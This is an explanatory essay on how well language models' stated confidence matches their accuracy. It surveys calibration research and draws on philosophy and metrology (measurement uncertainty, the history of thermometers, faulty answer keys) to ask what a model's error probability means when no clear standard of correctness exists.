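After pretraining a base model, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that post-trained models seemed miscalibrated, although a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this on several tests.

Later work has found the same pattern in many models. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, asked three families of open models trivia questions and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. In every family, the post-trained model was more overconfident than its base model. The developers of one family, Olmo2, released versions from several stages of post-training, and every kind of post-training they used harmed calibration.

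Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Post-training raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 49% to 58%, but it also raised the model's calibration error from 0.06 to 0.42. The calibration error of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose less, from 0.06 to 0.11. The average increase was about 0.16, and the chat format accounted for less than 0.03 of it.

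A likely reason is that pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule. It applies the logarithmic penalty to the probability of each next token, and when the possible answers are single letters, predicting the next token well is close to giving each answer its true probability. Post-training often rewards something else. The experiments by Damani and colleagues fit this explanation, since the usual reward made calibration worse on the six other sets and the reward with a penalty made it better. If this explanation is right, calibration gets worse because of what developers choose to reward, and they could avoid much of the loss.

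Like Kong and colleagues, Tan and colleagues used base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. They fed each post-trained model's answer to its base model and took the base model's average token probability as the new confidence. On the trivia questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. On SQuAD, another set of factual questions, the errors fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and from 0.60 to 0.32, respectively, but calibration was still very poor. A base model's reliability as a reference can therefore vary widely between sets of questions. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested.

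### How well current models do

Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human who took the test, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

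How well stated confidence tracks accuracy depends as much on the kind of question as on the model. On familiar trivia, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5's, with calibration errors below 0.05 for both. These figures are rough because the preprint used only 99 questions per model, and the models made only nine and eight errors. Stated confidence in the same answers also changed by 4 to 8 points on average when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning.

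At the other extreme, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports results on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. The post-trained models in its main comparison answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Their token probabilities were much less overconfident on the same questions than their stated confidence.

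Open problems in research mathematics are even less like the questions whose answers a model's developers could have marked. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems, then had it try. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine problems (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant estimate of 10% would have scored about 0.09.

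Even so, the model's AUROC was 0.714, about the same as in the example of 100 perfectly calibrated answers, although with only nine successes this figure is imprecise. The model usually gave higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve, so its estimates would have been fairly useful for choosing which problems to try first, but they would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how many it would solve. As with P(IK), the model's ranking of questions was more reliable than its probabilities.

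### An answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it appears to be, though an accurate estimate should depend only on the answer and the evidence for it. They gave the six post-trained models an MMLU question with one of its four options and asked how likely that option was to be correct. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message.

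The models gave higher confidence to the same option when it appeared as their own answer. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale that ran from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The open models also showed it on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

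If a model is right more often than its users, it has some reason to be more confident in its own answers than in theirs. But here the researchers assigned the answers, presenting each of the four options in turn as the model's reply. Three-quarters of the model's supposed answers were therefore wrong, and an answer's apparent source was no evidence of whether it was right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly relies on the process that produced its answer, as if it would have answered differently had it not been confident. They recommend showing a model its own answer as if a user had written it. This improved calibration in nearly every case but did not fully fix it. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 200% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, depending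 on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Roush recommends treating one's own confidence in much the same way. A user can get a language model to do this by changing the format of the question.

### When every repeat agrees

Zollo and colleagues tested agreement between repeated answers as a signal of confidence in nine reasoning models, using five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Answers that the models repeated more often were generally more likely to be correct.

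Their method needs only two answers per question to learn from. One pair of answers is little evidence about a single question, so the researchers pool many questions for which the model's first answers had similar token probabilities. If 80% of the second answers in a pool agree with the first, the method assigns a confidence of about 0.8 to new answers with similar probabilities. With enough questions, this confidence is guaranteed to be calibrated as a prediction of agreement.

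Confidence that predicts how often a model will repeat its answer isn't guaranteed to be calibrated as a prediction of correctness, as Zollo and colleagues note. Its error as a prediction of correctness is at most the error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. If a model repeats certain answers 90% of the time but they are right only 75% of the time, a confidence of 0.9 predicts agreement perfectly but overstates correctness by 15 points. More unmarked questions would neither reduce nor reveal this error. The researchers could establish that the gap was often small because they had marked answers for comparison.

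The gap is largest for mistakes that a model makes every time. In the small study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. One of these repeated errors was about the origin of the ambulance. Agreement between attempts, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, was a much weaker signal than the models' stated confidence.

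*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied such errors more fully in three families of models. It found that as models get larger, errors that vary between attempts become much rarer, while errors that stay the same remain about as common or become more so. For example, if a small model makes 20 varying errors and 10 constant ones, and a larger model makes 5 and 10, constant errors rise from a third of the total to two-thirds. Repeated sampling would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors. All four types of error-detection method that the study examined detected constant errors poorly. Combining a model's internal signals with those of a different model helped, because different models often made different mistakes.

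### When a familiar word has a new meaning

The results on trivia and mathematics come from questions judged by the standard of correctness the model encountered in training. The most direct test of the circularity objection would change that standard without telling the model. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) comes close to this by using words that a document defines in its own way.

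One of their examples comes from a real distribution agreement, which uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Asked whether that requirement covers a similar name that isn't on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly when it had only the clause and correctly when it also had the definition.

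The reporting clause could have the same wording in a contract that defined "Trademarks" broadly, so this is a practical version of the earlier example in which the answer key changes while the model stays the same.

For their most controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were common words with new meanings, made-up words, or common words with their usual meanings. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash multiple-choice questions about passages that used these terms, without giving it the definitions. The table covers 456 questions. Its last two columns give the AUROC for the model's stated confidence and for agreement among ten sampled answers.

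| Type of term | Questions | Answers wrong | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 156 | 44% | 0.463 | 0.557 |
| Invented word | 158 | 25% | 0.715 | 0.641 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 15% | 0.644 | 0.603 |
| All | 456 | 29% | 0.617 | 0.616 |

Across all the questions, the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. For common words with a new meaning, its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The 95% interval for those words runs from 37.6% to 55.4%, which includes the 50% expected by chance, so it doesn't show that the model was more confident in its wrong answers.

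The model did significantly better with invented words, although it lacked their definitions too. This is probably because an unfamiliar word is a sign that something is missing, whereas a familiar word with a new meaning looks like any other. But missing definitions can't fully explain the model's weak performance, since the AUROC was only 0.644 even for words with their usual meaning, though that figure is based on just 21 errors.

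Like the model that always reports 0.78, DeepSeek V4 Flash could still have been calibrated on the redefined common words by reporting 56% confidence every time. But it would have needed to identify these questions as a group and accurately estimate how often it got them wrong.

Repeating the questions didn't help much either. In a larger set of 761 questions, the model's initial answer was wrong 229 times, and in 93 of these cases all ten further samples gave the same wrong answer. Choosing the most common of the ten answers left 142 of the errors uncorrected. A different model was not a very independent check, since DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78% of the questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got wrong, versus the 29% expected if their errors were independent.

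Supplying the original definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term, without seeing the source, and answer using that instead. This fixed 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 71%.

Wu and Xiao tested whether definitions also make confidence more informative, using a different model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, which returns a confidence score with each answer. When they gave it short explanations based on the source, the AUROC of its confidence, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the invented vocabularies and from 0.636 to 0.868 on a set of contract questions. But the explanations also cut Jev's error rate on the invented vocabularies from 42% to 5%, and Wu and Xiao acknowledge that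 the few remaining errors may have been easier to detect. The result also doesn't show how the explanations would have changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence.

The results also call for caution because language models wrote most of the questions and the answer keys. Two other models checked a small sample, and both supported the key for 18 of 20 questions about the invented vocabularies but only 13 of 20 about contracts. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them disputed, and judged 14 defective, though removing these barely changed the main results. Some explanations also shared words with the correct option, which could have made it easier to pick. On 180 questions without this overlap, the original definitions still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%.

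The experiment supports only part of the objection. DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers were right or wrong relative to definitions it had never seen, and Wu and Xiao could count its errors and compare them with its confidence. Its self-estimates could therefore be accurate or inaccurate, as externalists would expect, but the missing definitions made them uninformative for some of the questions.

A weaker version of the objection's third premise therefore looks right. A model's training or input has to reflect the standard of correctness in some way, even if the model can't apply that standard to its answer. The trivia results suggest that confidence can be very informative when the standard from training still applies, although they come from different models and easier questions. On unfamiliar tasks, confidence is often poorly calibrated but still somewhat useful for ranking answers. When a familiar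 word like "Trademarks" has a new meaning and nothing in the passage indicates it, the model has no information that would make it less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

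## Questions with no settled standard of correctness

The contract defined "Trademarks", although the model never saw the definition, but some questions have no standard that anyone could look up. People ask language models whether famous conjectures are true, how to count things that nobody has defined, and whether it is wrong to eat meat. A model can add "10% chance that I am wrong" to any of these answers. Whether the 10% is defined depends on what is missing. People may lack only the answer, they may also lack a convention for what counts as correct, or there may be no fact for the answer to match.

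### An unproved conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed this for an enormous range of numbers, but mathematicians have no accepted proof or counterexample. If a model answers that the conjecture is true, that answer is presumably already right or wrong, though nobody yet knows which. Its error probability relative to a stated population of answers is then as well defined as the one for "1648".

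Checking the estimate is harder. Suppose a model judges 100 open conjectures, and mathematicians later settle 40 of them and find that the model was right about 36. Its accuracy on those 40 is 90%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. The 40 that were settled may not be typical of the 100.

The subjective view works less well here. If the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, a coherent thinker must give it a credence of 1, so a credence of 0.9 breaks the rules of probability. De Finetti's bets also measure such a credence poorly. Someone might be 90% sure the conjecture is true but think there is only a 60% chance that anyone will ever prove it. To them, a ticket is worth about 60 cents rather than 90 if it pays a dollar when a proof appears.

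Dummett's doubts about truths that nobody could ever recognize also matter more here than they did for a date in a reference book. A conjecture might be true without having a proof. Someone who rejects such truths would say that the model's answer becomes right or wrong only when there is a way to settle it. Most people who work on such conjectures seem to assume that the answer is already right or wrong.

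### A question that still needs a convention

In early 2006, observation could not settle whether the Sun had nine planets, because astronomers had no agreed definition of a planet. They knew about Pluto and had recently found Eris, a body of similar size. That August, the International Astronomical Union considered a definition that would have given twelve planets, then adopted one that gave eight.

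Suppose someone asked in spring 2006 how many planets orbit the Sun had answered "nine" and added "10% chance that I am wrong". The answer was right according to the textbooks of the time but wrong under the definition astronomers adopted that August. The 10% would have been meaningful as a forecast of the astronomers' vote, because the vote was a future event with a definite outcome. If it referred to neither the vote nor a particular definition, there was no single correct value to compare it with.

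Ambiguous questions from users are often easier, because the user had a particular meaning in mind, which the model can't observe but can estimate. Someone who asks when the Second World War began may mean the war in Europe, which began in 1939, or the war between China and Japan, which began in 1937. If 80% of the people who ask mean the war in Europe, the answer "1939" has about a 20% chance of being wrong by the asker's standard.

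If nobody has chosen an interpretation, the error rate is a range. Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible readings. A model's answers are wrong on both readings for 5 questions, only on the first reading for another 5, and only on the second for another 30. Its error rate is 10% if we always use the first reading and 35% if we always use the second. If we choose a reading separately for each question, the rate can be anything from 5% to 40%, and more information about the model won't narrow this range.

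### Where there may be no fact

Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true, and whether a model can be wrong about them depends on which view is correct. The table applies four common views to the answer "Eating meat is wrong".

| View | Status of the answer | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | True or false, whatever anyone thinks | Defined by the moral facts |
| Relativism | True or false by the standards of some person or society | Defined once someone specifies whose standards |
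| Error theory | False, because nothing is morally wrong | Defined, and equal to 1 |
| Simple expressivism | Neither true nor false, because it only expresses an attitude | Undefined |

Realists treat the question like an open conjecture, and relativists treat it like the number of planets. Only the last view removes the error probability altogether. Philosophers are similarly divided over judgments of beauty.

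Some expressivists still try to make sense of moral self-doubt. Simon Blackburn suggests that to worry that your moral view is mistaken is to worry that it wouldn't survive improvements in your outlook. A model's 10% error estimate could then be the chance that better reflection would overturn its answer. But deciding which changes count as improvements is partly a moral question too.

A model that is unsure which view is correct can't report its position with a single number. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that moral facts exist, and a 0.2 chance that its answer is wrong if they do. Its answer then has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of being wrong, a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of being right, and a 0.5 chance of being neither. The model could faithfully report a 10% chance that it is wrong, but a reader who subtracted that from 100% would conclude that it was 90% confident of being right.

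### Uncertainty in place of error

Scientists who study measurement have argued for decades about whether they can describe the quality of a result without mentioning the true value. Traditionally, the error of a measurement is the difference between the measured value and the true one. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, explain that this definition seemed unworkable because of the circularity objection, here applied to instruments. To calculate the error, one would already have to know the true value that one is trying to measure.

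The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, first published in 1993, was meant to avoid the problem. It describes the true value and the error as unknowable, and is built around uncertainty instead. It defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterizes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity someone intends to measure.

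Suppose a laboratory measures a steel block by comparing it repeatedly with a standard block. The spread of the comparisons gives their average an uncertainty of 1 micrometre, but the maker of the standard guarantees its length only to within 3 micrometres. Any error in the standard is the same in every comparison, so repeating the measurement can't reveal it. Repeated sampling likewise can't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

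Under the Guide's rules, the laboratory can treat every length within the maker's limits as equally probable. This gives a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7 micrometres. Combining the two components gives √(1² + 1.7²), or about 2 micrometres. The first component comes from observed variation, while the second is a degree of belief about a fixed length. The laboratory can calculate this figure without knowing the true length of either block.

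### Whether the true value comes back

*Truth and uncertainty* (von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase, 2022) argues that the Guide still relies on true values. The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and a companion document equates a quantity's value with its true value. The values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand are therefore candidates for its true value. The paper also questions whether a constant error in an instrument could be anything other than a constant distance from the true value.

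They argue that the Guide confuses defining a quantity with finding its value. The Colossus of Rhodes had a definite height, although nobody can measure it now. A definition can refer to an unknown value unless every definition must specify a procedure for finding the value. Externalists make the same reply about a model's errors. The Guide's use of degrees of belief also weakens its case against true values, since people can have degrees of belief about something they don't know.

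In *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads*, a referee's report on the paper, Possolo (2021) agrees that error and uncertainty are not fundamentally different concepts. But he finds less hostility to the concept of error in the Guide than its critics do. The Guide uses the word "error" 131 times. He also points out that his own institute, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its certified values as estimates of true values.

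The Guide's defenders can reply that "reasonably" refers to the evidence and the method, not to the truth. But it is hard to explain why 100.002 millimetres is a more reasonable value for the block's length than 150 millimetres without saying that the evidence suggests the block is close to 100 millimetres long. The laboratory can calculate its uncertainty without knowing the true length, but it seems to need the idea of a true length to say what the calculation is about.

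De Courtenay and Grégis treat the true value as a goal that gives laboratories a reason to correct their results. Their example is the radius of the proton, which physicists had measured using ordinary hydrogen. Experiments in 2010 and 2013 used hydrogen in which a heavier particle, the muon, replaces the electron. The new results differed from the old value by five standard deviations, and nobody could find a mistake in either set of measurements.

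In November 2014, the international group that recommends values for physical constants discussed whether to include the new muon results. One participant argued for including them because the group's job was to express the state of knowledge, not to find true values. The majority thought that averaging made no sense because one of the conflicting results was surely "plain wrong", and they left out the muon results to keep the conflict visible. The group's 2018 recommendation was close to the muon value, so the figure it had kept in 2014 was probably the wrong one. The majority could still reasonably say in 2014 that one of the results was wrong, even though nobody yet knew which.

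If two instruments differ by more than their stated errors allow, at least one of those errors is too small. Agreement doesn't prove the error estimates right, because the instruments may share a bias. Von Clarmann and colleagues think it is rational to trust the estimates anyway once they have passed enough demanding comparisons. Comparing three sets of measurements can show how much each instrument's readings vary at random, but not whether all three instruments share a bias. Comparing the answers of three independent judges can similarly show each judge's error rate.

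### The dispute over a new definition

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the Guide, published a new introduction to it in 2023. The introduction describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. The committee then considered a similar definition for its international vocabulary of measurement. According to *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025), by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), more than 2,000 people took part in an online discussion of the proposal that July.

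The proposed definition is "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Unlike the 2023 wording, it omits the word "true". Bich (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty*, gives two reasons for the change. The existing definition is too easily confused with that of standard uncertainty, which is one way to express uncertainty as a number. It is also too narrow for modern measurements, which may involve several quantities at once or use AI.

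In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) accept that the old definition is too narrow but oppose the new one. They object that doubt is a state of mind, whereas laboratories work with standard deviations. They also object to replacing a question about measured values, which people know, with one about true values, which people generally don't know. They prefer to define uncertainty as a "mathematical entity" that describes the spread of reasonable values, so that people who disagree about true values could accept the definition.

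Their remaining objection concerns measurands that have no single true value, which they consider the usual case in daily life. For example, if the definition of the steel block's length specifies a temperature but not a position, the block is slightly shorter standing up than lying down, because its own weight compresses it. Both lengths fit the definition, and metrologists call the spread between them definitional uncertainty. Someone could measure the block perfectly in both positions and still not know which length to report, as with the planets in 2006.

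Supporters of the 2023 wording want a unique true value because statistical theory relies on one. Slides from Italy's national metrology institute, INRiM (2022), call it a key element of estimation theory. Mari and colleagues answer that the mathematics should fit the things people measure. This seems right for loosely defined quantities, though the laboratory could also remove the problem by specifying the block's position.

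Von Clarmann and colleagues explain that the share of a gas in the atmosphere is meaningless at a single point, which contains a molecule of that gas, some other molecule or nothing. Scientists therefore have to choose a volume of air to average over. Anyone who states a model's error rate likewise has to choose a population of answers.

### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

*Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how early physicists judged thermometers before they had a reliable measure of temperature. Makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into 100 equal parts. But liquids expand differently, so thermometers containing different liquids matched at those two points but gave different readings between them.

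| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One could say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, so that 25, 22 and 5 are all correct by different standards. Realists thought temperature was a single property and at most one of the three readings was right. To find out which, they needed to know how a liquid's volume depends on temperature, but they couldn't learn this by experiment without already being able to measure temperature.

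In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid without relying on a thermometer already known to be accurate. He mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points and expected the mixture to be exactly halfway between, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. John Dalton and others rejected this assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

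Henri Victor Regnault's test, published in 1847, needed much less theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different pressures never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees, even near 340. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

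Regnault's test differs from Roxanne's check of a fuel gauge against itself, because thermometers could fail Regnault's test and some did. His test rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we can't accept as real anything that violates it.

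Passing the test doesn't prove that a thermometer is accurate. Suppose someone relabelled every air thermometer so that a reading of t became t²/100. The instruments would still read 0 and 100 at the fixed points and agree closely with one another, but 50 would have become 25. Regnault couldn't have told from his comparisons which scale was correct. He also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320. If both types had proved equally consistent, he couldn't have used the test to choose between them, and if every type had failed, the test would have ruled them all out.

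A developer could test a language model's confidence in a similar way by rewording each question without changing its meaning. If the model's confidence in the same answer is 90% for one wording and 60% for another, at least one of these figures is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. But a model that reports 90% every time may be consistent without being accurate, like the relabelled thermometers.

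### Answer keys with mistakes

People grade models against answer keys that contain some errors. Suppose a model matches 90 of 100 entries in a key, and 5 of the entries are wrong. If all 5 are among the 90 matches, the model has repeated the key's mistakes and 85 of its answers are correct. If all 5 are among the mismatches and the model was right each time, 95 are correct. Its true accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%.

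In general, if a model matches a share m of the key and a share e of the key is wrong, its accuracy is between m − e and m + e. Further assumptions can narrow this range. For yes-or-no questions on which the model and the key err independently, the accuracy is

(m − e)/(1 − 2e) = 0.85/0.90,

or about 94%. But if the model learned from the same sources as the people who wrote the key, they may share most of their mistakes, and its accuracy may be closer to 85%.

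Errors in the key can reverse a ranking. A second model that matches 92 entries, including all 5 wrong ones, scores higher than the first but has only 87 correct answers, while the first may have 95.

Zhai and colleagues' audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* left 28% of the items uncertain. If a model answers 40% of the other items correctly, its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 29% to 57%, depending on how many of the uncertain items it gets right. This assumes that every uncertain item has a correct answer. If some are ambiguous, the range also depends on how people decide to read them.

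Even the revised key may not be fully independent of the models it grades, because the auditors used language models for some of their checks.

A faulty answer key also affects confidence when developers use it in training. Suppose a model always answers a certain kind of question correctly, but 20% of the key's entries for those questions are wrong, and the model can't predict which. Training with a proper scoring rule will lead it to report a confidence of 0.8. That confidence is calibrated to the key, but it is 20 points too low because the model's answers are all correct.

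### Naming the standard

One remedy is to say exactly what would count as an error. A model could report "10% chance that this panel would reject my answer" instead of "10% chance that I am wrong". People can observe the panel's verdict, so the estimate is defined even for questions about morality or beauty, provided someone specifies the panel and how it decides.

"The experts would reject my answer" could mean that a given panel member would reject it, that a majority would, or that at least one would. These can have very different probabilities. If each member of a five-person panel independently has a 30% chance of rejecting an answer, the chance that a majority rejects it is only 16%, while the chance that at least one member does is 83%.

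Specifying a panel also changes what the model is estimating. Suppose a medical answer has a 5% chance of being false, and a panel judges such answers correctly 80% of the time, whether they are true or false. The chance that the panel rejects the answer is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 23%. Both estimates are accurate, but a patient needs the 5% figure, while someone taking an exam marked by the panel might prefer the 23% figure. A model trained to predict the panel's verdicts would learn to report 23%.

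How much this matters depends on what was missing. To count the planets, people needed a definition, and choosing a body to provide one settled the question. For Goldbach's conjecture, a panel of mathematicians might accept "true" almost unanimously without a proof, so a low chance of rejection wouldn't mean an equally low chance of error. On moral questions, a realist would treat the panel's verdict as evidence at most, since whole societies have approved of slavery. A relativist might accept the verdict as the standard if the panel represented the right people. In a later essay, Hume similarly made the joint verdict of good critics the standard of taste in art.

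Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, suggest a way to separate the two questions. To find the area of a sheet of paper, people treat it as a perfect rectangle and multiply its length by its width. The result can be exactly true of the rectangle, but how closely the paper resembles that rectangle remains somewhat uncertain. Likewise, a model can precisely estimate the chance that a panel will reject its answer, but its users still have to judge how well the panel's verdicts match what they wanted to know.
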